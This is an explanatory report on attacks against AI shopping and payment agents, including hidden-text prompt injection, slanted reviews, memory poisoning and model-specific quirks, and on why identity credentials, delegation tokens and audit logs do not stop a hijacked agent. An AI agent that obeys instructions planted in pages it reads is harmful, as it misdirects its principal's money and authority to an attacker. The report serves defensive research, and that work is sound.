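# Defences against attacks on AI agents beyond identity verification

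## How AI agents work, how they are attacked, and what an identity check does

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by reading content and calling tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a payment service. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Agents already shop, handle email and write software, and the businesses they deal with want to know who they are dealing with. They can check this with verified identity, a cryptographic credential that ties an agent to a key, an operator or a principal. But content that an agent reads during a task can lead it to do something its principal never wanted, even if its credential is valid.

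### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle that drives Codex, OpenAI's software agent. A program around the model, called the harness, builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are numbered fragments of text, and the model produces more tokens in reply. The reply is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as opening a file. If the model requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and runs the model again. The cycle can repeat for hundreds of calls before the model produces a message for the user.

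Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, write the loop as a formula. The user sets a task $x$. At step $t$ the agent observes $o_t$, such as a web page, and takes the action $a_t = \mathcal{A}(h_t)$, where $h_t = \{x, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t\}$ is the history so far. The user's task is one item in that history, and after twenty web pages it may be a tiny share of the text that determines the next action.

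The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one run. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. Many agents also have a memory, which is a set of notes that the harness loads into prompts in later sessions. Text from a web page can therefore keep influencing an agent after the page itself is no longer in the context window.

### Why instructions and data arrive together

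Markers in the prompt separate the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own output and the results of tool calls, and models learn in training to give some of these more weight than others. But the markers are part of the same stream of tokens as everything else. Inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", as David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

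Older technologies had the same fault, and engineers fixed it. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes the fix, a 1980s standard that moved the control signals to a separate channel. Databases got parameterised queries, which stop the engine from running a user's input as a command. David C thinks there is a good chance language models will never get an equivalent.

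Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how models represent role labels internally. They trained small classifiers on identical passages wrapped in different role markers, so that the classifiers could learn only the markers' effect on a model's internal state. When they marked real user messages as tool output, the classifiers still gave them a 76–88% probability of being user text across four models. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the attack worked 2% of the time when the planted command had the lowest probability of being user text, and 70% of the time when it had the highest. The four models are mid-sized, at 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the internal measurements may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

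Attackers can exploit this without talking to the agent. People had been typing hostile instructions into chatbots since at least 2022, a practice called prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider could plant the instructions in material the model would later retrieve, and called this indirect prompt injection. In tests on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever page a user had open, instructions hidden from the user on that page steered the chatbot, often for the rest of the conversation. Bing's filters blocked some prompts when a user typed them but let the same kind of prompt through from a page. In a test application with a memory, the model saved part of the attack to its notes, and reading them after a reset put it back under the attacker's control. The paper showed that the attack was possible but did not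 report a success rate.

### Three attacks on a printer purchase

Suppose an office manager tells an agent to buy a laser printer for under $300. The agent has a valid credential, so any shop can confirm that it acts for the manager's firm and may spend the firm's money. The agent searches for printers, opens a seller's page and reads the description and customer reviews, all written by strangers.

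In the first attack, the page contains a sentence that the browser does not display but the model still receives. The sentence instructs the agent to pay a deposit into another account. Planting instructions in material an agent reads so that it obeys them is called content injection. If the agent obeys, the bank receives a payment order from a genuine agent with genuine authority, and an identity check gives the bank no reason to refuse. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because someone has tricked it into using its legitimate authority for them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

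Wang and colleagues measured how often such attacks work in a functioning mock shop. They planted text only where ordinary reviewers and sellers can write, and tested two browsing agents, each running on GPT-5 and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, both models from 2025. The attacks succeeded in 41.67% to 68.59% of runs, depending on the combination of agent and model. Success also depended heavily on the attacker's goal. When the planted text promoted a product from the category the user wanted, the attack succeeded in 70.83% of runs on one agent and 79.17% on the other. When the attacker wanted something other than a purchase, the rates fell to 5.56% and 27.78%.

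The second attack, semantic manipulation, steers an agent's conclusions with slanted, misleading or false content rather than orders. For example, the seller fills the page with glowing reviews of an overpriced printer, and the agent concludes that it is the best choice. In *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over many steps, a shopping agent found near-cheapest options on clean pages. With persuasive phrases added to search results and product pages, its choices shifted towards items two to three times as expensive; in one run it paid $49.99 after seeing a price of $13.71. Wang and colleagues changed only the product image of one multipack of soft drinks, adding false promotional cues, and the agents' selection of that pack rose from 10% to 76.67%. A low customer rating cut this to 23.33%. A filter that looks for commands would find none in the printer reviews, and the seller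 could pass an identity check because it may be who it claims to be.

For the third attack, the seller has learned that agents built on one particular model tend to obey a certain wording, and puts that wording on the page. The weakness here is model-level susceptibility, a model's own tendency to obey or be swayed by text it reads. Wang and colleagues came across a clear case when they paired a malicious review with a star rating that contradicted it. The attack's success against GPT-5 dropped from 55.56% to 19.44%. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash it stayed at 86.11%. (The mismatch is no defence in practice, since whoever writes the review also picks the rating.)

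Models also differ in which products they choose. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, shuffled eight products at random on a mock shop page and recorded what each model chose. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the left-hand column and Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones. Telling a model to ignore position made no significant difference. A routine update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top. The researchers also had an AI system rewrite sellers' product descriptions. A single rewrite produced a significant gain in market share in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model.

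A seller who finds such a quirk can use it against every customer whose agent runs on that model, but how often the attack succeeds also depends on the software around the model. In Wang and colleagues' tests, swapping GPT-5 for Gemini raised the attack success rate by 26.92 percentage points on one browsing agent and by 0.86 on the other.

### What the identity check establishes

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer computes a signature from a message using a key they keep secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the message. According to *Digital Signatures*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a signature provides assurance that the claimed signer signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. The recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence, which makes it hard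 for the signer to disown later, according to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*.

A credential is a signed statement about the holder of a key, for instance that the holder is an agent acting for the manager's firm. In delegation, the principal grants the agent limited authority, here to buy one printer for under $300. The agent may pass part of that authority on, for example to a second agent that handles payments.

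If the seller signs the page, the signature proves that the seller published those words, but a false review passes the check as well as a true one. If the agent signs a payment order, the signature proves that the agent's key signed it. The result is the same whether the manager or hidden text prompted the payment. NIST lists identity and prompt injection as separate problems. In February 2026 it released a draft concept paper on agent identity, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The accompanying notice from NIST (2026) asked the public about identifying, authorising and auditing agents, and about controls against prompt injection.

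Identity checks help more against slanted reviews, though indirectly. A reputation system turns records of past dealings into a score that others use to decide whom to trust. It needs sellers and reviewers to keep the same names long enough to build a record. The standard way to cheat is a Sybil attack, in which one party creates many identities and uses them to pose as separate parties. A seller who can open a thousand reviewer accounts can write a thousand good reviews, each correctly signed.

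Proving its identity can even make an agent easier to attack. Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues point out in *AI Agent Traps* that if agents had to disclose their identity when they access content, a hostile site could serve them tailored malicious text while showing human visitors a harmless page.

### Six classes of trap

Researchers at Google DeepMind posted that paper on the preprint server SSRN in March 2026. It sorts hostile content by the part of the agent targeted. The printer examples in the table are illustrations.

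| Class | Target | In the printer purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Text invisible to people tells the agent to pay another account |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slanted reviews make a poor printer look like the best one |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | A false record in the agent's notes favours one brand in every later purchase |
| Behavioural control | Action | A visible command on the page makes the agent send out the firm's card details |
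| Systemic | Many agents at once | A false report of a shortage sends thousands of agents to one seller |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | The agent gives the manager a misleading summary to approve |

The classes overlap. Franklin and colleagues use "content injection" only for commands that people cannot see. The broader category of planted instructions covers both hidden and visible commands, and includes much of behavioural control as well. Sybil attacks belong to the systemic class.

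The evidence for the classes is uneven. Franklin and colleagues describe the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes as "more theoretical", threats they expect to emerge as agents start trading with one another at scale. Franklin made a stronger claim on social media, writing that "every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*. Both statements can be true, since a proof of concept may be a single laboratory demonstration. Much of the paper's support for the systemic class comes from analogies with stock-market crashes, pricing algorithms and fake drivers on navigation apps, rather than from tests of language-model agents.

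Three problems need examining in an agent that already has a valid credential: planted instructions, slanted or false content, and the susceptibility of the model itself. Susceptibility has no row of its own in the table, but it is a factor in every row. Franklin and colleagues expect systemic attacks to work partly because agents built on similar models respond to the same signal in similar ways.

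### How researchers keep score

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks an agent still completes with a defence switched on. Judging a defence requires both measures, because an agent that refused every task would stop every attack but be useless. In one test in *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter cut the success rate of prewritten attacks to zero but also lowered utility from 89.5% to 54.4%.

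Many of the published figures come from *AgentDojo* (2024), a test suite by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues. It measures utility without any attack, utility under attack (the task completed with no harmful side effects) and the attack success rate. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the suite simulates workplaces, banks, travel bookings and team chats, and has more than 900 pairings of an ordinary task with a malicious one. After each run, a program checks what changed in the simulated world, such as whether money moved. Wang and colleagues instead used a language model as the judge, and it agreed with human annotators on 90.66% of its verdicts about attack success.

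Success rates from different studies are hard to compare, partly because studies define success differently. Franklin and colleagues cite a benchmark in which simple planted instructions partly diverted agents in up to 86% of scenarios, but attackers achieved their full goal far less often. Another reason is that a less capable agent may never reach the planted text. When Wang and colleagues started an agent directly at that text, the attack succeeded in 97.2% of runs, compared with 70.8% when the agent had to find it from the homepage. More capable agents may therefore be more exposed than these benchmarks suggest. An attack can succeed even when the agent completes the user's task. Attacks aimed at the user succeeded in about half of runs but disrupted the user's task in fewer than a fifth.

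Test results also depend on how hard the attacker tries. Researchers write a fixed attack in advance and do not change it to suit the defence, whereas they revise an adaptive attack in response to how the defended agent behaves. If fixed attacks rarely succeed, the reason may be only that nobody tried a different wording.

### Kinds of evidence

Some of the evidence comes from reading protocols and law. This can't show how often agents are hijacked, but it can show what a credential commits its holder to and where responsibility is unsettled. For instance, Franklin and colleagues note that if a hijacked agent commits a financial crime, the law has not settled how liability is split between its operator, the model's provider and the website's owner.

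Theorems and provable designs can rule out a whole category of attack, whatever wording the attacker tries, but only if their assumptions hold. For example, a proof that no web page can trigger a payment no longer guarantees this if the agent's owner has switched on a tool that the proof did not cover.

Controlled experiments isolate causes. Allouah and colleagues shuffled the products at random, so they could attribute a change in sales to position rather than quality. But the numbers are specific to the models and attacks tested, and they become outdated quickly. The agents in most of the experiments above ran on models from 2025 or earlier.

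The only way to find out what attackers do and how they harm people is to observe systems in use. *Agents of Chaos* does this in part, with researchers probing agents that had email accounts and persistent memory in a live laboratory. Records from real deployments provide more direct evidence, but they undercount the most successful attacks because people don't report attacks they haven't noticed, such as one that leads a manager to accept an overpriced printer.

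## What a verified identity proves, and who can be held responsible

The office manager's agent can hold a valid credential and still pay a stranger. Whether that counts as a failure of the identity check depends on what the credential covers, and people use "agent identity" to mean several things.

### Four kinds of identity

In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed about 80 papers, standards, laws and industry reports and sorted agent identity into four kinds. The last column applies each kind to the printer purchase.

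| Kind | What it identifies | Usual record | In the printer purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained weights and architecture | Model card, hash of the weights | The language model, which other firms' agents also run on |
| Agent | A configured deployment | Agent card, hash of the standing instructions | The firm's purchasing agent, with its instructions, browser and payment tool |
| Workload | One running process | Short-lived certificate | The copy of that agent running on the firm's server this afternoon |
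| Delegated | Authority from a principal | Access token | Permission to spend up to $300 on a printer |

Model identity is a poor credential because model cards, in which developers describe how they trained and tested a model, give no cryptographic guarantee that the running model matches the description. Agent identity is easy to change, since an operator can edit the instructions or add a tool without changing the model's weights, and an attacker can inject text or steal a key. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related weaknesses at this level. Workload identity distinguishes between copies, since one configuration may run as thousands of processes at once. Delegated identity can attach to any of the other three.

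The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) lists the context an agent runs with as one of five layers. Two agents on the same model can behave very differently because their instructions differ, and current identity standards have no way to record that difference. NIST has not settled the matter. Booth and colleagues asked whether an agent's identity data should stay fixed or change with each task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisations.

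### From a running process to a payment

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a way to join these identities. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) combines existing standards into a chain that runs from the agent's process to the service the agent is trying to use.

The chain starts with attestation, in which a provisioning service inspects the agent's running process before issuing it a credential. SPIRE, a widely used program for this job, checks the account the process runs under, the fingerprint of its software package and details from the cloud provider against registered values. If they match, SPIRE issues a credential that links an identifier to a public key. A rogue program on the same machine can't get the agent's credential just by requesting it. Kasselman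 and colleagues want credentials to expire quickly, so that the service can inspect the process again at each renewal. For riskier uses, the service may require several independent signals, such as evidence from a secure chip.

Next, the agent has to show that the credential is its own. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who copies them. A key-bound token works only for the holder of a private key. For each request, the agent builds a short message

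$$m = (\text{recipient},\ \text{expiry time},\ \text{serial number},\ H(w)),$$

where $w$ is its credential and $H(w)$ is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if $w$ changes. The agent signs $m$ with its private key. The recipient takes the public key from $w$ and checks the signature, then checks that the recipient field is correct, the time has not run out and the serial number is new. A thief who copies $w$ from a log file can't sign a fresh $m$.

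Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the language model access to any credentials, because hidden text could trick it into revealing them. Instead, the software around the model signs its requests. This protects the keys from theft, but a tricked model can still request a tool call, and the software will sign it.

The last link is the delegation token. It usually relies on OAuth 2.0, the protocol behind prompts to let an app see your calendar. The manager logs in to an authorisation server and approves the agent's request, and the server issues an access token. One field in the token identifies the manager and another identifies the agent, so the bank can see who is acting and for whom. If the manager had given the agent a password instead, the bank would see only the manager.

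Each further delegation should narrow the permissions and never widen them. If $S_0$ is the set of actions the principal allowed and $S_i$ is the set that the agent at step $i$ may take, then

$$S_0 \supseteq S_1 \supseteq \cdots \supseteq S_n.$$

A payment service can also exchange the access token for a transaction token, which fixes the details of a single transaction, so someone who steals it can't use it for a larger amount.

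OAuth handles one step of delegation well, but Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that can prove, at the third or fourth step, which person authorised which agent to do what. Services also lack a shared vocabulary for permissions. If one company's token allows "purchasing" and the next company's allows "payments", software can't tell whether the second permission is narrower.

### The hijacked agent passes

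Now suppose all of this works perfectly, and the agent opens the seller's page with the hidden sentence.

1. The provisioning service has already inspected the agent's process and found the registered software. The hidden sentence is on someone else's website and has not altered the software.
2. The model reads the page and requests a payment of $280 to the attacker's account, described as a deposit on a printer. The agent's software signs the request with the genuine key, and the bank verifies the signature.
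3. The bank looks at the delegation token. It identifies the manager and the firm's agent and sets a limit of $300. The payment is within the limit.
4. The payment service issues a transaction token that fixes the details. From here on, the cryptography protects the attacker's payment against tampering.

The checks show that the agent's action $a$ belongs to $S_n$, and therefore to $S_0$. But the manager wanted an action from a much smaller set $W$, the purchases that would get the firm a decent printer. The attacker needs only an action in $S_0$ but outside $W$.

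One defence is to shrink $S_0$ until it is close to $W$. A token that named the payee would have blocked this payment, but the manager didn't know which shop would have the best printer, and finding one was the agent's job. Kasselman and colleagues call the agent's task its "mission" and expect a planning step to translate it from ordinary language into permissions, but they leave the method of translation out of scope. If the agent plans after reading a hostile page, the attacker may be able to influence the permissions it asks for.

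Stronger cryptography does not help when an attacker has hijacked a verified agent. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which code it is running. Otsuka and colleagues point out that it will still run a hijacked agent, because the agent's code has not changed. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, would correctly show that the agent had permission to open the database it was stealing from.

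Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) go further in *Binding Agent ID*, using such proofs to show that the registered program ran and that its registered owner was operating it. This would catch someone who swapped in different code. But the registered program here reads web pages and acts on them, so the proof would also hold for the hijacked run.

The bank could ask the manager to approve the payment. In the IETF proposal, the authorisation server can send an approval request to the manager's phone, and a click in the agent's window does not count as authorisation. This stops the fraud if the manager notices that the payee is wrong. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, warns that people who get too many requests start to approve them by reflex.

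### Why the agent is a confused deputy

The textbook example of a confused deputy is a compiler that has permission to write to a billing file because it records usage there. A user without access to that file tells the compiler to save its output under the file's name. The compiler uses its own permission and overwrites the billing data.

A good fix for the compiler is to have the user's request carry the user's own permissions, and to have the compiler use those when it saves the user's output. The operating system then blocks any write to the billing file, because the user doesn't have permission to change it.

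The same fix is hard to apply to the printer purchase because the attacker never makes a request. The attacker writes text, the model reads it, and the agent makes its own request. The seller has no authority over the firm's money, but the payment request reaches the bank with the manager's permissions, and nothing in it shows that the payee's account number came from the seller's page.

Otsuka and colleagues describe a related gap in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A tool call carries no verifiable reference to the consent or policy that justified it. Adding one would help auditors but would not stop this attack, since the fraudulent payment would refer to the manager's approval of a printer purchase, as an honest one would. To tell the two payments apart, the software has to use information-flow control to track where the account number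 came from.

MCP also makes the problem worse because once an agent has authenticated to an MCP server, it can use every tool on that server without another credential check. An agent that only needs to look up prices may also be able to issue refunds.

### What identity does stop

Without identity checks, the attacker could write to the bank, claim to be the firm's agent and ask for the money, without needing a hidden sentence. Attestation and signatures prevent this kind of impersonation, so an outsider has to steal a key, compromise the firm's systems or manipulate the agent.

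Key-bound tokens also stop replay, in which an attacker records a valid request and sends it again. The serial number, expiry time and recipient field each block a version of this attack, but only if the recipient checks them. A bank that ignores serial numbers will accept a repeated request until it expires.

Signatures also protect messages between agents. If the purchasing agent passes the payment to a second agent, an attacker on the network might try to change the account number or forge a message saying that the manager has approved a higher limit. The payment agent can detect both if messages are signed. An encrypted connection alone may not be enough, because companies often route traffic through intermediaries that end one connection and open another, which loses the original sender's identity. A signature on the message stays with it through the intermediaries. But if hidden text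 has already hijacked the purchasing agent, the agent's false messages will carry a genuine signature.

Narrow delegation limits the damage even when the attack works. The attacker gets at most $300, and only while the token is valid. The OpenID Foundation recommends that tokens for most agent operations expire within minutes.

Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google started for communication between agents, lets an agent publish a card describing its skills and its operator. The publisher can sign the card, but no third party vouches for the contents. An operator can also run hundreds of copies of an agent under one credential unless something ties the credential to a particular machine. This matters a great deal for systems that count votes or ratings.

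### When disclosure helps the attacker

As Franklin and colleagues warned, a hostile site could use an agent's credential to recognise the agent and show it a malicious page. A manager who checked the page afterwards would see only a harmless version.

The more a credential reveals about an agent, the better an attacker can tailor the attack. The malicious review with a mismatched star rating usually failed against GPT-5 but not against Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a seller who knew which model was visiting could choose an attack that works on it. Several proposals write a fingerprint of the model into the credential to stop operators from secretly swapping models, but a hostile seller could use the same fingerprint to decide which weaknesses to try.

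The simplest precaution is for the agent to browse anonymously and present its credential only when it pays. Shops that want to keep unidentified bots out may not allow this, and a site may still recognise an automated browser by other signs, such as how fast it clicks.

An agent can also reveal less by using a zero-knowledge proof, which could show that a registered firm has authorised it to spend a certain amount without naming the firm or the model. The shop would still learn that its visitor is an agent. Otsuka and colleagues add that such proofs hide a credential's contents but not the pattern of checks, so anyone who sees enough checks can work out much of what a firm's agents are doing.

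The agent could also fetch the page a second time without a credential and stop if the two versions differ in substance. This would raise false alarms, because honest shops also show different visitors different prices and recommendations. Finally, the shop could sign the pages it serves. One of the signature standards in the IETF proposal supports signing responses. A signed page would give the firm proof of what its agent saw, and a shop might hesitate to sign a malicious one. These precautions follow from how the protocols work, and it would take experiments to show how much each one helps.

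### Tracing the payment

The manager notices the missing $280 a week later and first has to find out whether a person or an agent sent it. Nobody can tell when people lend agents their own passwords, because the logs record the agent's actions as the person's. The OpenID Foundation's members report private equity firms whose AI assistants log in to email with partners' credentials, and insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. Giving agents their own credentials solves this problem, and the OpenID Foundation calls it its most important recommendation.

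A credential also has to lead to someone who can answer for the agent. Lin and colleagues distinguish between holding the agent itself liable, which would require the law to treat it as a person, and treating it as a tool tied to a human or an organisation. They argue that only the second is workable, because AI has no legal standing and agency law attributes an agent's acts to its principal. A framework by Tobin South and colleagues, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarises, also aims to keep a clear chain of accountability back to the person who delegated to the agent.

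The OpenID Foundation wants systems to log who issued the token, which agent received it, who the original principal was, what the token allowed and for how long, how each delegation narrowed it, and what the service decided. Kasselman and colleagues require logs that reveal tampering. The usual technique is to include a hash of the previous record in each new one, so changing an old record breaks every later link.

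For the fraudulent payment, all those fields would look right. The log would prove that the firm's agent made the payment with the manager's authority, but it wouldn't explain why. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) similarly argues that current auditing often captures isolated events without consistently recording delegation or what the user intended. It proposes records that link intent, delegation, authorisation and execution. An auditor who saw "buy a laser printer" beside a payment to a private account would then know where to start investigating.

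To find the cause, the investigator needs the text that the agent read. The seller may have changed the page since, or may have shown it only to agents, so the firm has to keep its own copy. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) distinguishes an attestation, which is only as reliable as the party making it, from evidence, which others can check. A hash of the exact request and response, signed at the time and chained to earlier records, counts as evidence and can show which page the agent received.

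Even a perfect copy of the page does not prove that the page caused the payment. The agent may have read twenty pages, and the harmful instruction may have come from a note it saved in its memory weeks earlier. The investigator could run the agent a hundred times with the page and a hundred times without it. If the agent made the payment in sixty of the runs with the page and none of the runs without it, that would be strong evidence that the page was the cause. But a model can give different outputs for the same input, so the test yields only a probability. The provider may also have updated the model since the payment.

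Revocation, the cancelling of a credential, limits further harm but does not recover money already lost. The OpenID Foundation wants a switch that immediately cuts off one agent without locking its owner's account or stopping other agents. Kasselman and colleagues describe a system in which services receive a signal when a credential loses its validity and must stop accepting it without undue delay. However, someone must first notice that the agent has been hijacked. Otsuka and colleagues observe that identity systems cannot detect when an attacker has taken control, because the token, the signature and the model's fingerprint all remain valid.

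### Who is liable

The manager's firm, the model's provider and the website's owner could each face a claim over the payment, and each has a defence. The firm set a sensible limit and had no way of knowing about the page. The provider trained a model that followed a stranger's instruction, but it didn't choose the tools or the spending limit. The site's owner hosted the text, but a reviewer the owner has never met may have written it. If so, the reviewer is the only person who clearly did wrong, and may be impossible to find.

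Otsuka and colleagues found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents as of April 2026. The EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk but does not assign responsibility when a delegated agent exceeds its mandate, and the United States had no federal law on AI identity. Courts can still apply the ordinary law of contract, agency and negligence, but it is unsettled how they would apply it to an agent that stayed within its formal permissions while working for an attacker.

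Verified identity could affect who bears the loss, because the signed payment order identifies the firm but not the reviewer. The order also doesn't show whether the provider could reasonably have trained the model to resist the attack. The firm is therefore the easiest party to pursue, whether or not it is at fault. To shift part of the loss to someone else, it would need the saved page, preferably signed by the site.

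Longer chains and shared agents make this harder. If the firm's agent hands the payment to another company's agent, which uses a third company's agent, the three companies may keep logs that can't be matched up. The OpenID Foundation gives the example of an assistant in a chat channel with twelve members who have different permissions. Current frameworks can't express whose permissions apply, so it may be unclear who the principal was.

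### Where the standards stand

Much of this is still in draft. NIST took comments on its February concept paper until April 2, 2026, and received over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference session listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. As of November, the project was still collecting comments on a rolling basis, according to NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the agency now writes "SI", for superintelligence, instead of "AI"). NIST had released a summary of the responses and set up a resource hub, but had not yet published a draft project description or the practical guidelines that the project is meant to produce.

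By September 2026, the IETF's working group on workload identity had adopted the proposal by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a version under the group's own name. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which may change a good deal before publication. The drafts by Kuehlewind and Birkholz and by Sharif are individual submissions that the IETF has not endorsed.

### Can sanctions work on an agent?

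In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue that reputation, like any scheme that punishes bad behaviour afterwards, is unsuitable for language-model agents. In a reputation system, others judge what an actor does, and their judgement affects whether anyone will deal with that actor again. The actor cares about this, so it behaves better.

Hu and colleagues list eight conditions that the loop needs. The actor must persist, behave consistently over time and meet the same parties repeatedly. Both it and the community must remember what happened. Others must be able to observe its conduct and learn from its punishment. Punishment must hurt, and a new identity must be expensive. They also cite a result by Nowak and Sigmund, who modelled people who help strangers in order to earn a good name. Such cooperation can last only if

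$$q > \frac{c}{b},$$

where $q$ is the probability of knowing the other party's reputation, $c$ is the cost of helping and $b$ is the benefit to the person helped. A verified identity can raise $q$, because it lets people attach a record to the right party.

But Hu and colleagues think agents fail most of the other conditions. An agent's operator can swap its model, instructions or memory while keeping its name, and its persona changes with its prompt. A bad rating doesn't change the model's weights, so the agent learns nothing from it, and anyone can copy the agent or throw it away. Hu and colleagues compare rating such an agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder. They propose setting rules in advance and enforcing them while the agent acts.

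The best reply is to punish the principal, which can work even if the agent feels nothing. A firm persists, keeps records, dislikes losing money and can't cheaply become a different firm. If its agents keep making fraudulent payments, banks can charge it more or refuse its business, which gives it a reason to buy better defences. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying each agent's actions to a human principal for a limited time, with collateral pledged in advance.

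The reply meets most of the eight conditions, but consistent behaviour remains a problem. A firm with a spotless record can switch to a weaker model, which that record doesn't cover. A provider's routine update can also change what an agent does, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash's product choices. Even a careful firm can fall victim to a new kind of attack. A principal's reputation is therefore a reasonable guide to whether it pays its debts, but a much poorer guide to whether its agent will resist the next hidden instruction. Hu and colleagues are right that protection against such instructions has to be in place before the agent acts.

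### Providers who refuse to cooperate

*Cooperation Is Not a Safety Property*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), objects that most proposed identity schemes rely on someone willing to issue or confirm an identity. It lists four cases in which that fails: open-source models that have no provider, laboratories that cooperate only in part, hostile providers that don't want anything traced to them, and companies in countries beyond a regulator's reach. Accountability matters most in these cases, so a scheme that covers only willing participants may miss the worst offenders.

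But a bank can turn away a hostile provider's agents without the provider's cooperation, by refusing any payment request that comes without a credential from an issuer it trusts. The issuer doesn't have to be the model's provider. In the IETF proposal, the credential describes the running process and the authority behind it, so a firm that runs an open-source model on its own server can get one like any other firm. Ramil and colleagues also propose comparing an agent's behaviour with the expected behaviour of its declared model. They argue that this would expose a swapped model even if the issuer had been compromised. The comparison would help much less against a hijacking, because the declared model is still running.

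Refusing an agent works only when it has to ask for something. The seller who hid a sentence on the printer page and the people who wrote the fake reviews never presented an agent credential to anyone.

Identity verification also burdens honest users. Otsuka and colleagues warn that strict requirements favour organisations that can afford identity systems over those that are trustworthy. Employees whose useful but unregistered agents get blocked tend to move them to channels that nobody logs or supervises. Otsuka and colleagues suggest researching tiered checks that require strong credentials only where the risk is high. For the printer purchase, the agent could need no credential to read a product page but a strong one to move money. It could then also browse without telling every seller what it is.

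## Why reputation needs identities that are hard to multiply

Suppose three real customers have each given the printer's seller two stars out of five. The seller opens twenty accounts and gives itself five stars from each. The average is now

$$\frac{3\times 2+20\times 5}{23}\approx 4.6,$$

and an agent that sorts sellers by rating will put this one near the top. All twenty-three reviews can carry valid signatures. The same trick works where agents vote, since one party's fake agents can sway a group's answer. Three theoretical results, published between 2001 and 2005, explain what it takes to prevent this.

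### Telling one party from many

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked whether a computer on a network can tell that two unfamiliar identities belong to two separate parties. In his model, every message reaches everyone and an identity is a fingerprint of a public key. Conditions on real networks are less favourable, so anything impossible in the model is also impossible there. Without a trusted authority, a computer can either test an identity directly or accept it because other identities vouch for it.

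A direct test has to require work that one party could not do for two identities at once. For example, the computer sends each identity a random value $y$ and sets a deadline for finding values $x$ and $z$ such that the hash of $x$, $y$ and $z$ joined together ends in $n$ zeros. The only way to find them is trial and error, which takes a number of attempts proportional to $2^{n-1}$, while checking an answer takes one hash. Someone posing as ten strangers has to solve ten puzzles before the deadline.

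But the puzzle can't be harder than the weakest honest participant can manage. An attacker with $\rho$ times that participant's resources can therefore pass as $\lfloor\rho\rfloor$ parties, and $\rho$ can be large if the attacker rents a data centre while honest participants use laptops. The computer also has to test everyone at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can use the same machines to solve one puzzle after another, gaining an unlimited number of identities.

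Vouching has similar problems. If $q$ participants are enough to vouch for a new identity, $q$ conspirators can vouch for as many fakes as they like, and so can one attacker with enough computing power to pass as $q$ participants. Even a weak attacker gains if honest participants test identities at different times. It can present a different identity to each group of $q$ participants, and each group will vouch for the one it saw. With 1,000 honest participants and ten vouchers required, the attacker gets 100 identities.

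Preventing all this would require participants to have nearly equal resources, tests to run simultaneously across the whole system, and each identity to be vouched for by more others than there are attackers. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for a large system, which leaves a central authority as the only option. However, *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that certification works only if the authority gives each party exactly one identity, and that Douceur gives no way to ensure this.

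A company that runs all the agents in a system can be its own authority, and a group of companies with shared rules can appoint one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes both arrangements from open environments, where agents meet on public infrastructure that nobody governs centrally. Sybil attacks are hardest to prevent in these open environments.

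### What cheap names cost newcomers

An attacker can also use identities one after another, cheating someone, dropping the name and coming back as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how this harms everyone else.

In their game, players from a large population meet in random pairs each period, and each player either cooperates or defects. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. After each period, a fraction $\alpha$ of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can look up the history of every name.

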